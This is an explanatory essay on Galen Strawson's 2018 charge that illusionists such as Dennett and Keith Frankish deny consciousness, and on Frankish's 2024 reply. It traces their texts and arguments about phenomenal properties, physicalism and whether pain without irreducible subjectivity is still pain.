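# Galen Strawson's "consciousness deniers" critique and Keith Frankish's response

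## What the dispute is about and where it took place

Galen Strawson and Keith Frankish are philosophers of mind who disagree about conscious experience, such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain. In March 2018 Strawson, of the University of Texas at Austin, argued that some philosophers deny that anyone has ever had such experiences, and he called this denial the silliest claim ever made. Frankish, of the University of Sheffield, defends illusionism, a view that Strawson counts as an example of this denial. Frankish replies that illusionists accept that experience exists but reject a theory of what it is.

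When someone shuts a finger in a car door, their pain can be described in two ways. The first description lists reactions to harm: the hand jerks back, the heart races, attention fixes on the finger, calm thought becomes difficult, and the person badly wants it all to stop. The second covers only how awful the pain feels, and treats that awfulness as distinct from all these reactions and as something the sufferer knows immediately, in a way nobody else can. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, calls these pain in the functional sense and pain in the phenomenal sense. Strawson and Frankish agree that the reactions occur. They disagree about whether the awfulness is something further, and about whether someone who says it isn't has denied the pain.

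A functional state's nature consists in its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Frankish uses "functional" broadly, so fine detail about neurons can belong to a state's function if it makes a causal difference. Phenomenal properties, or qualia, are the felt qualities that experiences supposedly have, such as the painfulness of pain. Philosophers often introduce them through Thomas Nagel's 1974 remark that a creature has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that creature. Nagel thought such facts are accessible from only one point of view. Frankish calls such properties "irreducibly subjective", meaning that only the subject can know them and no third-person description captures them. Phenomenal realism is the view that experiences have phenomenal properties. Realists typically add that people know these properties by direct acquaintance, simply by having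 the experience, without an intervening representation that might be wrong. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. In stricter versions it is also a physical duplicate of a person.

### Strong and weak illusionism

Phenomenal realists face what David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain how brain states come to have phenomenal properties. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, sorted the possible responses by comparing them with responses to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. An investigator could accept the power as real and revise physics to account for it. This corresponds to radical realism about consciousness, which includes dualism. The investigator could instead accept the power as real but look for an explanation in known forces, such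 as electromagnetism. This corresponds to conservative realism, which most physicalists hold. Or the investigator could treat the power as a trick and try to find out how the trick works. This corresponds to illusionism, which holds that experiences lack phenomenal properties but introspection represents them as having them.

Frankish considered calling his view, illusionism, eliminativism about phenomenal consciousness. He decided against that name because it suggests that belief in phenomenal properties is simply a theoretical error and that talk of them has no use. Strawson calls the view eliminativism anyway. The word "illusionist" was already used in this debate in 1944, when the American philosopher R. W. Sellars said he was "not an illusionist with respect to the qualities of human experience", as quoted in Strawson's *A hundred years of consciousness* (2019).

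Many conservative realists think that introspection misleads people about some features of experience. On their view, phenomenal properties are real physical properties, but people mistakenly think them private, infallibly known, impossible to put into words, or intrinsic (belonging to the experience in itself, apart from its relations to anything else). Frankish calls this weak illusionism and says that "weak realism" would be an equally good name. He himself holds strong illusionism, which he calls simply "illusionism". On this view, there are no phenomenal properties at all. Experiences instead have quasi-phenomenal properties, which are physical properties, perhaps messy and gerrymandered ones, that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property normally triggers the introspective representation of a felt redness.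 Frankish also uses names borrowed from soft drinks. Classic qualia are phenomenal properties with all the disputed features, such as being impossible to put into words, diet qualia are what the weak illusionist hopes to keep, and zero qualia are the quasi-phenomenal properties.

Frankish thinks weak illusionism is unstable. It denies that feelings are private, intrinsic and ineffable, so it must explain what remains that is still a feeling. If all that remains is a property that causes people to judge that they have feelings, weak illusionism has become strong illusionism. This is more a challenge than a proof, since Frankish writes only that he doubts anyone can meet it. He also concedes that a physicalist can resist this conclusion by accepting that feelings are real and physical even though we cannot explain how.

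Strong illusionism replaces the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem so vividly to have phenomenal properties. The explanation must be functional throughout, because it would defeat itself if it explained the illusory feel of a pain by a real feel in the act of introspecting the pain. "Illusion" is therefore defined functionally too: someone under the illusion that a pain has a felt awfulness has the psychological reactions they would have if the awfulness were there, including a disposition to believe in it. That disposition persists even in people who accept illusionism.

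Illusionism is still a research programme that has mostly yet to explain how the illusion it posits arises. In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to commentators on the original article, Frankish (2016) admitted that illusionists could at best offer "vague sketches" of how this might happen. In 2024 he proposed more specifically that the brain monitors its own pattern of reactions to a stimulus and builds a simplified model of that pattern, which people mistake for awareness of a simple inner quality. He still introduces the evolutionary part of this account with "I suspect".

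Frankish has also changed how he describes the thing he denies. In 2016 he presented phenomenal properties mainly as anomalous, meaning that established science seems radically unable to explain them. By 2024 he thought that "irreducible subjectivity is the heart of the matter", and he made its denial the core of illusionism. This view still allows for a good deal of subjectivity of other kinds, since each organism has its own perspective on the world and its own pattern of reactions to it. Frankish denies that experience has any aspect that is in principle closed to third-person study.

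Strawson is still a target under the revised description. In 2019 he described experience as ineffable, private, and subjective, with a certain intrinsic character. By "private" he meant that only the creature having the experience knows its felt character directly. This view of experience is at least very close to what Frankish rejects, though Strawson regards it as something everyone knows and Frankish regards it as a substantial philosophical theory.

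### Two physicalists

Strawson is a physicalist, or materialist (he uses the words interchangeably), although he insists that experience has felt qualities that physics cannot describe. He holds that everything that concretely exists is wholly physical, and he thinks it beyond reasonable doubt that human experience is a matter of neural activity. He admits that he has no idea how this can be so. He finds this ignorance disappointing but unsurprising, because he thinks physics describes only the structure of matter, not its inner nature.

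Strawson is also a panpsychist, meaning he thinks that every concrete thing involves experience. Stubenberg explains his reasoning in a review of *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, the 2006 volume built around Strawson's main paper on the subject. Strawson holds that reducing experience to something non-experiential amounts to denying it, and that it would take magic to get experience out of matter that wholly lacks it. So if experience is physical, at least some of the ultimate constituents of matter must involve experience. Since it would be arbitrary to suppose that only some do, it is more reasonable to suppose that they all do.

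Most of the commentators in the volume rejected this. Several complained that it was really dualism, with the word "physical" stretched to cover two very different things. Strawson replied that he defines "physical" by pointing to examples, including tables, chairs and experiences, and that anyone who dislikes the label may call his position realistic monism. The complaint has some force against the label but less against the 2018 essay, where Strawson does not argue for panpsychism and needs only the claims that experience exists and that physics gives no reason to think it non-physical.

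Frankish's physicalism is more familiar, and he places himself in the tradition of W. V. Quine, who held that science, broadly construed, gives our best picture of reality. Strawson also claims Quine, describing him as a naturalist who was fully realist about experience. In the 2016 article, Frankish mentions Strawson only in passing, as a radical realist who makes phenomenal properties intrinsic to basic physical entities. He objects that this makes all physical causation phenomenal, but allows that a radical realist can be a physicalist. Illusionists don't have to be physicalists, and James Tartaglia, who commented on Frankish's article, combines illusionism with the view that reality is fundamentally non-physical.

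### The order of the texts

The dispute began with a 2016 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Frankish wrote the lead article, and Blackmore's contribution, *Delusions of consciousness* (2016), describes nearly twenty responses to it. Frankish then answered the respondents, sorting them into advocates, explorers, sceptics and opponents. The advocates included Daniel Dennett, whose work since the 1980s is the main source of illusionist ideas, and Jay Garfield, who found similar views in Buddhist philosophy.

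Strawson's essay *The Consciousness Deniers* appeared online in The New York Review of Books on 13 March 2018. It was adapted from his book *Things That Bother Me*, published the same week. In the essay, he gave the name "the Denial" to the claim that no one has ever really had any conscious experience. On 3 April the magazine published a letter from Dennett and Strawson's answer. Dennett protested that of course consciousness exists and "just isn't what most people think it is". Strawson relied on quotations from Dennett's own work, above all the line "We're all zombies" from *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He also quoted Dennett's footnote to that line, which said that quoting it out of context would be desperate intellectual dishonesty.

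Strawson describes the magazine essay as an abridgement of his 2019 paper in the Colombian journal *Estudios de Filosofía*, and much of the wording is the same. The paper's addition most relevant to the dispute is an appendix, "Dunking Dennett", which expands the April answer.

Someone who knows the March essay as an attack on illusionism may expect to find Frankish in it. His name does not appear there. Strawson's list of deniers changed from one text to the next:

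| Text | People Strawson names as deniers |
|---|---|
| Essay in The New York Review of Books, 13 March 2018 | Brian Farrell, Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty, Daniel Dennett |
| Answer to Dennett, 3 April 2018 | Dennett, Keith Frankish, Jay Garfield, Mark Siderits, Stanislas Dehaene |
| Strawson, 2019 paper | Farrell, Feyerabend, Rorty (who "steps back in 1979"), Dennett, Alex Rosenberg, Frankish, Garfield; also Paul Churchland, as strongly inclined to the Denial |

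The 2019 paper cites Frankish's and Garfield's articles in the 2016 journal issue. The March essay arguably covers Frankish too, by description. In it, Strawson says he has in mind at least everyone who fully subscribes to functionalism about the mind, and he attacks the idea that the seeming presence of experience is an illusion.

Frankish answers Strawson by name in the 2024 article, published in the journal *Neuroethics*. Most of the article concerns the ethical consequences of illusionism, and Frankish cites Strawson as someone who worries that illusionists abolish suffering. Both passages he quotes come from "Dunking Dennett", so he is defending illusionists in general against remarks that Strawson aimed at Dennett. Dennett read and commented on an earlier version of the article. Frankish also slightly rewords Strawson's account of the Denial, describing it as Strawson's label for the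 denial of phenomenal properties. Most of their dispute is about whether denying these properties amounts to denying experience, as Strawson believes, or is very different, as Frankish does.

Frankish does not seem to have replied directly any earlier, at least in a separate piece. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary of his position that he verified on 1 September 2025, includes a list of his publications, and no title from 2018 to 2024 mentions Strawson. Two of the titles, *What if your consciousness is an illusion created by your brain?* (*Aeon*, 2019) and *What is illusionism?* (*Klēsis*, 2023), suggest general introductions. Titles alone cannot rule out a passing remark about Strawson. The summary also cites a 2022 paper with K. Sklutová on the related question of why pain is bad.

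Frankish did answer other critics in those years. When the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup attacked illusionism, Frankish replied, and Kastrup responded in *No ghost, just a shell* (2020). Frankish has since restated his view for a wider audience in *Consciousness is not what it seems* (2025).

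## Strawson's case that physicalists have no reason to deny experience

Strawson thinks physicalists can accept experience without giving anything up, so he has to explain why some of them came to think otherwise. His explanation starts with behaviourism in psychology and moves on to naturalism in philosophy, the view that everything that exists belongs to the natural world.

### How a method became a doctrine

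Behaviourism began as advice about method, and its founding text is John Watson's 1913 paper *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*. As Strawson tells the story, the first behaviourists didn't doubt that people have experiences. They complained that introspective reports were too imprecise for science, and proposed to study only behaviour, which anyone can observe and measure. Strawson finds the same complaint in Henry Maudsley in 1867 and in Auguste Comte some thirty years earlier.

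Philosophers then turned the method into the claim that experience is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. Strawson finds early signs of this claim in 1921, and by 1925 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad had spent several pages refuting it, though he worried that it was too flimsy to deserve the effort. In 1950 Brian Farrell, the earliest of Strawson's deniers, thought that science was on the brink of rejecting the notion of experience, which he compared to the notion of witchcraft in a society absorbing Western ideas. Even B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist in psychology, did not go that far. He wrote in 1953 that he objected to inner states because they were irrelevant to his kind of analysis, not because they didn't exist.

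Some of Strawson's own evidence complicates his account. He mostly blames philosophers for the denial of consciousness, but he also quotes James Pratt complaining in 1936 that psychologists had gained scientific respectability by denying consciousness or treating it as having no effects. His example of a psychologist who took up the denial is Karl Lashley, who set out in 1923 to show that "I am conscious" means only that certain physiological processes are going on in the speaker. Strawson also thinks that experience is entirely a matter of neural processes, but he rejects Lashley's claim that the statement means only that such processes are occurring.

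Strawson's claim that the Denial began in the twentieth century is also doubtful. Frankish, drawing on Garfield, points out that the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu held an illusionist view long before modern science. If illusionism is a form of the Denial, as Strawson says, then at least one denier was influenced by neither Watson nor physics.

### The pizza theory

Philosophical behaviourists say that they reduce experience to behaviour rather than eliminate it. Reducing something usually doesn't mean denying that it exists. A chemist who thinks that chemical processes are nothing over and above physical ones hasn't denied that chemical processes occur. Strawson accepts that if X is just Y, and Y exists, then X exists.

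Strawson denies that this helps the behaviourist. Suppose someone holds that consciousness is really just pizza. Pizza exists, so the pizza theorist can sincerely say that consciousness exists. Yet the theory plainly denies consciousness, Strawson argues in The New York Review of Books, because we know what experience is like and we know that it isn't pizza. He thinks we know in the same way that it isn't behaviour.

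Strawson admits that this begs the question, since he assumes exactly what his opponent disputes. He thinks begging the question is sometimes right, when a theory is crazy enough, and he agrees with the philosopher Georges Rey that nobody can defend experience against a denier without doing it.

The pizza comparison shows that saying "X exists, it's just Y" isn't enough to make someone a believer in X, but it doesn't settle whether behaviourism is a case of this. A behaviourist can refute the pizza theory with ordinary evidence, because people are often in pain with no pizza nearby. That kind of evidence won't refute behaviourism, because pain and the disposition to pain behaviour do seem to go together. Strawson replies to this objection in a note that the two theories are equally bad in the one respect that matters. But that respect matters only if people already know, just from having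 experiences, that no set of dispositions could amount to one. Strawson's argument depends on this claim, which the pizza comparison illustrates but doesn't support.

Strawson extends the charge to functionalism. He quotes an abridged version of Paul Churchland's definition, which mentions only a mental state's causal relations to bodily behaviour and so makes functionalism look much like behaviourism. Functionalists also count a state's relations to other inner states, and illusionists rely heavily on these to explain the supposed illusion. Strawson would say that no number of such relations adds up to a feeling. He may be right, but this reply depends on the same claim to knowledge as before.

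### The argument from naturalism

By the 1960s, Strawson thinks, behaviourism was no longer the main motive. Ullin Place in 1956 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959 had published influential papers on sensations and brain processes, and philosophers such as Rorty now denied experience in the name of naturalism. Strawson considers this worse. Behaviourism at least implies that experience doesn't exist, whereas naturalism implies nothing of the kind. His 2019 paper sets out the reasoning he attributes to these philosophers, which comes to this:

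1. Conscious experience cannot be physical.
2. Everything that exists is natural.
3. Everything natural is physical.
4. So conscious experience does not exist.

The argument is valid. Lines 2 and 3 together imply that everything that exists is physical, so if experience existed it would have to be physical, but according to line 1 it can't be. As a physicalist, Strawson accepts lines 2 and 3. He can't accept line 4, because he thinks the existence of experience is more certain than that of any other natural phenomenon. He therefore rejects line 1 and concludes that experience is physical, since it exists and everything that exists is physical.

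Line 1 is Descartes's view. Earlier materialists, back to Democritus, held that experience was physical. Strawson finds it funny that the philosophers he has in mind share Descartes's view, because they routinely make fun of Descartes. Descartes at least had an excuse, since in the physics of his day matter consisted of small pieces of various shapes bumping into each other, and it seemed obvious that nothing like that could be an experience. Strawson thinks that even Descartes had private doubts after Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed him in their letters.

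Strawson thinks modern materialists believe line 1, even though modern physics has done away with the little bits, because they overrate how much anyone knows about matter. He quotes David Lewis, one of the most influential materialists of the last century, who said in 1994 that "the physical nature of ordinary matter under mild conditions is very well understood". In *Real Naturalism*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Strawson objects that a living brain is itself ordinary matter under mild conditions, and that nobody understands how experience arises there.

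### The silence of physics

Strawson rejects line 1 on the basis of a point about physics that he takes from Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who both made it in the 1920s. Physics states its results in numbers and equations, which describe quantities and the structure of relations between things, but not what the things are like in themselves. Eddington illustrated this with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll: "Eight slithy toves gyre and gimble in the oxygen wabe; seven in nitrogen." The numbers distinguish oxygen from nitrogen and support successful predictions, even though nobody has said what a tove is.

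To know that experience can't be physical, we would have to know enough about the intrinsic nature of physical things to see that it excludes experience. Physics describes only structure and leaves open the intrinsic nature of whatever has that structure, so it can't show that experience isn't physical. Eddington asked what we know about atoms that makes it incongruous for them to make up a thinking object, and Strawson answers that we know nothing that does.

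Russell added that people do know something of the intrinsic nature of physical stuff in one case, their own experience. If physicalism is true, an experience is literally part of the brain, and people know its quality by having it. This claim is much more contentious. Dennett found it strange that anyone could learn the essential nature of something just by undergoing it, and compared the idea to cancer patients thinking they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. Strawson needs Russell's addition to say what physics leaves out, but not to say that physics fails to rule experience out.

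Even the negative point has limits. Strawson concedes in a note that if physics conveys the distinctively spatial and temporal character of spacetime, its content isn't purely mathematical. He also assumes there is more to physical things than their structure. Someone who thinks structure is all there is would deny that physics leaves anything out.

Our ignorance about the physical world also counts against some of Strawson's other views. Stoljar, in *Underestimating the World*, agrees with him that people wrongly assume they know in outline what the physical world is like, and that this assumption causes most of the trouble about consciousness. But Stoljar thinks that anyone who takes this ignorance seriously loses their reason for holding that consciousness is fundamental, as panpsychists do, since physical features that nobody has yet thought of might give rise to consciousness without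 being conscious themselves. This objection doesn't affect the case against line 1, and Stoljar also finds the denial of consciousness wildly implausible. But he wonders how Strawson can call it the silliest claim ever made while himself denying that free will exists, a claim Stoljar finds just as hard to believe.

### What exactly cannot be physical?

Illusionists also reject line 1, if "experience" means seeing, hearing and being in pain. Frankish says that neural processes, in a body and an environment, can explain all of these. But he doubts that an irreducibly subjective property could be physical, because a physicalist would have to explain how a physical property could be accessible from only one point of view. So illusionists accept something like line 1 only if "experience" means having irreducibly subjective properties.

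On that reading the argument still works, but it shows only that there are no irreducibly subjective properties. To conclude that experience doesn't exist, one must also assume that nothing counts as an experience without such a property, which Strawson believes and Frankish doesn't. Strawson would say that Frankish can reject this assumption only by changing the meaning of "experience", but the argument from naturalism doesn't establish that charge.

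Strawson's treatment of Lewis has the same problem. Lewis wrote in 1995 that the most formidable opponents of mind-body identity were the "friends of qualia". Strawson concludes that Lewis wasn't the identity theorist he considered himself to be. He argues that a real identity theory says qualia are neural processes, and nobody can identify two things while denying that one of them exists. This argument works if "qualia" just means what experiences are like. But if Lewis meant a special kind of property that physicalism excludes, he could deny qualia and still identify pain with a brain process.

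Whether the silence of physics refutes line 1 on the second reading depends partly on what "physical" means. Frankish uses the word for structural and dispositional properties of the sort that third-person science describes, so on his usage an intrinsic felt quality isn't physical, more or less by definition. Strawson treats "physical" as a word like "water" or "iron", which picks out a kind of stuff whose nature people may have badly wrong. His usage leaves open whether a felt quality is physical. Tartaglia's *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* sides with Frankish, arguing that phenomenal properties are conceived in direct opposition to physical ones, so we have to give up either consciousness or physicalism. But Tartaglia is talking about both "as ordinarily conceived", and Strawson's physicalism is not the ordinary kind.

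More importantly, Frankish's case doesn't depend on showing that physical things can't have phenomenal properties. Philip Goff, one of the commentators on his 2016 article, defended a view much like Russell's, on which phenomenal properties are the intrinsic nature of physical things. Frankish conceded that this need not conflict with science, since science couldn't detect such properties. He objected that they would be a "fifth wheel", because they yield no predictions about how anything behaves, and nobody can compare their own with another person's, or even reliably with those they had in the past. He would consider the view if every attempt within ordinary science failed.

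Strawson's diagnosis fits someone who argues that experience doesn't exist because it can't be physical. It doesn't apply to Frankish, who argues that irreducibly subjective properties would explain nothing. That premise is weaker, and harder to rebut by pointing to the limits of physics. Strawson can reply that he counts felt qualities among the facts any theory has to start from, and doesn't postulate them to explain behaviour.

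A physicalist can also keep qualia without relying on the claim that physics doesn't describe the intrinsic nature of matter. In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog proposes that when someone attends to a pain and thinks about how it feels, the pain itself forms part of the concept they are using. That gives them a direct grasp of the pain which no neuroscientific description provides, even if the pain is a brain state. Physical explanations of pain would therefore seem to leave something out whether or not physicalism is true. Frankish replied that this explains at best why feelings seem non-physical, not how they could be physical. Strawson would presumably not count the lack of such an explanation as a reason to deny feelings.

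### Ordinary explanations first

Dennett replies to Strawson that researchers should exhaust ordinary explanations of consciousness before turning to radical ones. Similarly, people who think they have seen a magician saw a lady in half should exhaust the more mundane possibilities before they talk of time travel, wormholes or real magic. Ordinary science has explained reproduction, metabolism, growth and self-repair, all of which once seemed baffling. Dennett allows that consciousness might still require a revolution in science. But evolution has given animals many shortcuts for coping with a complicated world, and he thinks researchers should first check whether one of these makes people's consciousness seem more magical to them than it is.

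Strawson could agree with much of this. In the March essay he doesn't ask anyone to overthrow physics, only to admit how much it leaves open. His panpsychism is more like the wormholes, though the essay doesn't depend on it. He would object to the comparison itself, because what the magician's audience seemed to see differs from what happened on stage, and Strawson denies that how pain seems can differ from what it is.

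If Dennett is right, physicalists have a reason to try illusionism early, but this is not a reason to believe it. Frankish endorses trying it early in roughly that spirit, as the rational course while the neuroscience of consciousness is still rudimentary.

### Could physics explain pizza?

When the philosophy blog Leiter Reports asked its readers in *Galen Strawson on “the Great Silliness”* whether the March essay was fair, one commenter used Strawson's pizza example against him. According to the commenter, Strawson argues that physics describes only the structure of matter and so can't explain how matter can be conscious. The commenter objects that, unless Strawson says more about the difference between structure and nature, the same argument shows that physics can't explain how matter can be pizza. The commenter was apparently David Wallace, since the next person in the thread answers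 him by that name. Strawson's 2019 paper approvingly quotes a David Wallace on how little real particle physics resembles the popular picture of it.

This objection to the case against line 1 doesn't work. Strawson uses the limits of physics to show that physics can't rule out that experience is physical, and he can say the same of pizza. He complains that some philosophers infer from those limits that experience isn't physical, an inference nobody makes about pizza.

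The objection is stronger against the idea that physics leaves out something essential to experience. Suppose a scientist has explained how a pizza's dough rises, why its cheese melts and what the pizza does to a hungry person. Few people would think the pizza was still unexplained because the intrinsic nature of its particles remained unknown. If experience is different, the reason can't be that physics doesn't describe its intrinsic nature, because physics doesn't describe the pizza's either. Strawson would say that people know from their own case that experience has a felt character beyond its structure. The commenter calls this a "table-thumping appeal to intuition". That seems a little harsh to me, since intuition has to come in somewhere, but the argument does get its force from intuition.

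### Explaining the deniers

Strawson doesn't think two intellectual mistakes are enough to explain the Denial, because he can't see how clever people could have made them, so he turns to psychology. Among many others, he quotes Cicero, who said that nothing is so absurd that some philosopher won't say it, and Descartes, who said that scholars take more pride in their views the further these are from common sense. Strawson adds that people come to believe what they hear often enough, that scholars build elaborate defenses around their pet ideas, and that there may be an Oedipal thrill in defying ordinary opinion. He also suspects a link between the Denial and childhood trauma, though he says he is "not at all sure about this".

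None of this is evidence against the deniers' view. It explains how people could come to believe something false, so it is relevant only after someone has shown that the view is false. Most of it would apply equally well to panpsychists, who also defend a surprising theory against common sense. Frankish suspects, more mildly, that his own opponents may be unwilling to test their intuition because they fear losing their sense of self or their sympathy for people who suffer, but that isn't evidence against realism either.

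## Frankish's reply: rejecting a theory of experience, not experience

Strawson expects the people he calls deniers to protest that they believe in consciousness. He thinks they can say this only because they have "looking-glassed" the word, which means using it in a way that excludes what it actually means. He compares this to Humpty Dumpty's insistence in Lewis Carroll that a word means whatever he chooses. Dennett and Frankish both say that consciousness exists, but if Strawson is right, this doesn't show that they aren't deniers.

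### Dennett's zombies

Strawson's main evidence is Dennett's line "We're all zombies". Shortly before that line, Dennett defines zombies as not conscious and adds that there is nothing it is like to be one. A zombie that lost an arm would feel no more pain than the robot in *The Terminator*. Strawson points out that Dennett's definition uses "conscious" in its ordinary sense, and infers that on Dennett's view nobody is conscious in that sense.

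Dennett warns in a footnote against quoting the line out of context, so Strawson supplies more context. In 1993 Dennett said that phenomenal properties over and above informational and functional ones are an illusion produced by bad theorizing. The same year he agreed that two organisms exactly alike in behavior must be exactly alike psychologically. In 2013 he said that the subjectivity supposed to distinguish people from zombies is an illusion. He accepts that feelings and pains exist, but only as informational or computational processes, which Strawson thinks a zombie would have too.

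These quotations show that Dennett thinks nothing separates people from zombies. But that could mean either that people lack something they thought they had, or that a being with all our abilities would be as conscious as anyone could be, and so wouldn't deserve the name "zombie". Dennett seems to mean a bit of both. He told The New York Review of Books that he denies conscious experience only "in the sense that Strawson insists upon". Strawson understands this, since he says a zombie is fully conscious in Dennett's sense of the word. So they largely agree about what Dennett believes, and disagree about whether it amounts to denying consciousness. The quotations don't settle that question, though Strawson thinks they do. Still, "We're all zombies" was a very misleading way for Dennett to put his view.

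Frankish doesn't have to defend everything Dennett said. He counts fine neural detail as part of what a state does, so he can reject the claim that identical behavior guarantees identical minds. The zombie in Strawson's quotations is only a behavioral duplicate. Frankish could agree that some such duplicates would feel nothing, such as a machine that made the same movements through quite different inner workings.

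### A punch on the nose

Frankish begins his reply by saying that what people ordinarily mean by "consciousness" is an empirical question, and he concedes that many may well think of it as irreducibly subjective. Illusionists expect this, since they think introspection disposes everyone to believe it. But people can be wrong about the nature of something they talk about all the time. The ancient Greeks called epilepsy the sacred disease, and when Hippocrates proposed that it wasn't a divine affliction, he wasn't denying that people had seizures. Likewise, the biologists who stopped believing that a vital force animates living things didn't deny that those things were alive.

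Frankish admits that these parallels help him only if he and the realist are talking about the same thing. Hippocrates and his opponents could point to the same patients, and Frankish similarly proposes to pick out experiences by pointing to examples. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a distinctive state that he strongly dislikes and has learned to call "pain". He can tell when he is in such a state, and often when others are. Only a philosopher, he says, could seriously doubt that an injured, whimpering dog is in pain. Recognizing these states is a skill that doesn't require a theory of what they are. Other examples are the states people enter when they look at a ripe banana or taste Marmite.

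Frankish calls these paradigm conscious states. Realists and illusionists both accept that the states occur, but illusionists deny the realist claim that they have an irreducibly subjective aspect. Frankish adds that he could also pick them out with the realist's own phrase, as the states people describe as being "like something" to undergo. Using the phrase this way doesn't commit him to the realist's account of it, just as a historian can discuss the disease that the Greeks called sacred without believing in their gods.

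In a note he describes this as a paradigm case argument, in which someone answers the claim that there are no Xs by pointing to a standard example of an X. Strawson believes that consciousness exists and claims that illusionism implies it doesn't. Frankish replies that a punched nose produces a standard example of pain, and that illusionists accept that this state occurs.

### Do the examples need a theory?

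Strawson also introduces experience by example. He says that anyone who has seen or heard anything, been in pain, or suddenly remembered a missed appointment knows what it is, and that if someone still asks, you can give them a sharp kick. But he goes further than Frankish, saying that having an experience directly acquaints you with its intrinsic qualitative character, and that this is the only thing he will mean by "consciousness". On that definition, illusionists do deny consciousness. Frankish thinks defining it this way is no more persuasive than defining "epilepsy" as a disease with a divine origin.

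Examples can teach people what "pain" means without Strawson's addition. Children learn the word from grazed knees, long before they have views about intrinsic character. In the 2016 journal issue, Eric Schwitzgebel defined consciousness as the most obvious feature that typical examples of experience share and that clear non-examples lack. Frankish welcomed this as a neutral description of what everyone is trying to explain. Martine Nida-Rümelin used a similar method against him, pointing to cases like pain and sadness and referring to whatever they have in common. Frankish agreed that they have something in common, but suggested that it was a cluster of introspective representations and dispositions that create the illusion of an inner quality. Pointing to examples can't settle whether he is right.

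Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, objects that people understand a list of examples only because they have already attended to their own experiences. Frankish can accept this. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Tom Clark, who defends the reality of felt qualities, he says that people recognize experiences "straight off" through some introspective mechanisms. He thinks that with practice they might stop conceiving of these states as having qualitative feels and still recognize them. So he relies on introspection to identify the states but not to reveal their nature. Balog thinks that identifying a state through introspection also reveals its nature, but the examples alone don't support this claim about acquaintance.

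A more serious difficulty is that pointing to examples doesn't always save a concept. In a village that believes in witches, everyone may point to the same three women. Someone who says that these women have no magical powers is saying that there are no witches, not offering a better theory of them. Farrell compared experience to witchcraft, not epilepsy. We can't use a paradigm case argument to decide which comparison is right, because a believer in witches could use one too.

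The important question is how much of the concept is left once the false belief is gone. A doctor can describe a seizure in full without mentioning the gods, but someone without magic is not a witch. Strawson would say that pain without its felt character is like a witch without magic, since that character is what pain is and not a theory about it. Frankish would say that a lot of pain remains, including the distress, the racing heart and the desperate wish for it to stop. Frankish seems more convincing on this comparison, because the man with the punched nose still has something to complain about. But Strawson can reply that words like "distress" also refer to feelings, and that Frankish is entitled only to their functional side.

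Frankish also has to explain why he keeps some words and drops others. Jesse Prinz argued in 2016 that people learn phenomenal terms from examples, so if the examples turn out to be physical states, the terms refer to those states and realism is true. Frankish replied that a word learned from examples can also carry a description, and that if the description is badly wrong, continuing to use the word is misleading. Strawson could say the same about Frankish's use of "conscious". Frankish's answer relies on distinguishing everyday words such as "pain" and "feeling", which he thinks don't depend on the mistaken theory, from philosophers' terms such as "qualia", which he thinks do.

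### Is the quarrel about words?

In *Are Feels Real?*, Clark (2022) rejects this division, arguing that it is contradictory to say that pain feels a certain way but has no qualitative character, and that illusionists should treat all talk of how things feel as fiction. Frankish replied in *Phenomenal Consciousness* that people have feelings in the everyday sense, and that describing how a pain feels gestures at a pattern of reactions. He compared looking for the feel apart from the reactions to looking for a university apart from its buildings. Clark answered with dictionary definitions to show that "quality" is also an everyday word, which people apply to their sensations before they have any theory. That is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't show that people who use it mean something no third-person description could capture.

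Balog had already objected in 2016 that Frankish was covertly reintroducing qualia. Frankish had said that experiences can be "like something" in a functional sense, meaning that the person has information about them through introspection. Balog thought that anyone who allows this is a realist. Frankish replied that he didn't think our current notion of what experience is like is functional. He meant that people might come to think of their inner lives in functional terms as they learned more about introspection.

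This concession helps Strawson. If the current notion isn't functional, someone who already uses the phrase functionally is departing from it, and "looking-glassing" isn't an absurd name for that. Frankish can still say that he is correcting a conception rather than changing the subject, but not that he means by the phrase just what everyone else means.

Some disputes about illusionism are probably verbal. The illusionist François Kammerer (2024) notes in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that some physicalist views accept so much illusion that the difference between weak and strong illusionism becomes only one of wording. Two physicalists might agree that nothing is irreducibly subjective, and agree about how the brain misleads people on this, but disagree only over whether to call what remains "phenomenal consciousness".

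Strawson accuses Frankish of misusing the word "consciousness", but even if both gave up the word, they would still disagree about whether a complete third-person account of an experience leaves anything out.

### If no one has ever suffered

Strawson also makes a moral charge. He writes that if the Denial is true, there is no suffering, despite depression, famine, torture and genocide, and no one has ever really caused anyone pain. He adds that this would solve the problem of evil, the difficulty of explaining why an all-powerful and good God allows suffering. He knows that Dennett believes in suffering, but says that what Dennett means by it isn't real suffering, because zombies and robots can suffer in that sense just as we do.

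This charge against Frankish adds little to the one about words. If the state that follows a punch on the nose is pain, illusionists believe in pain. A realist might instead object that illusionists accept that pain exists but leave out what makes it bad.

Frankish answers that the badness of pain lies in how it affects us, in reactions such as the desperate wish for relief and the sense of being helpless and afraid. He can still call pain intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself and not because of something else it leads to, since a functional state can be bad in that way. He offers this only as a sketch and says that ordinary ethics doesn't depend on it, because people agree that pain is bad without agreeing on why.

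Pain asymbolia gives this account some support. People with the condition recognize their pains but no longer find them unpleasant or distressing, as Frankish mentioned in 2016 while discussing something else. This suggests that a pain without the usual reactions isn't so bad. A realist can reply, however, that these people lack a feeling of unpleasantness.

Balog thinks no functional account can explain value. She imagines Zombie-Mary, a super-intelligent being who knows all the neuroscience but has no feelings, and who sees a roadside accident without any gut reaction. Balog says such a being couldn't understand why pain is bad, and that if illusionists are right, we are all like her. But Balog also makes Zombie-Mary a physical duplicate of a person with feelings, so she would flinch at the accident, her heart would race and she might run to help. The example is persuasive largely because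 we picture someone who does none of this, and illusionists don't think people are like that.

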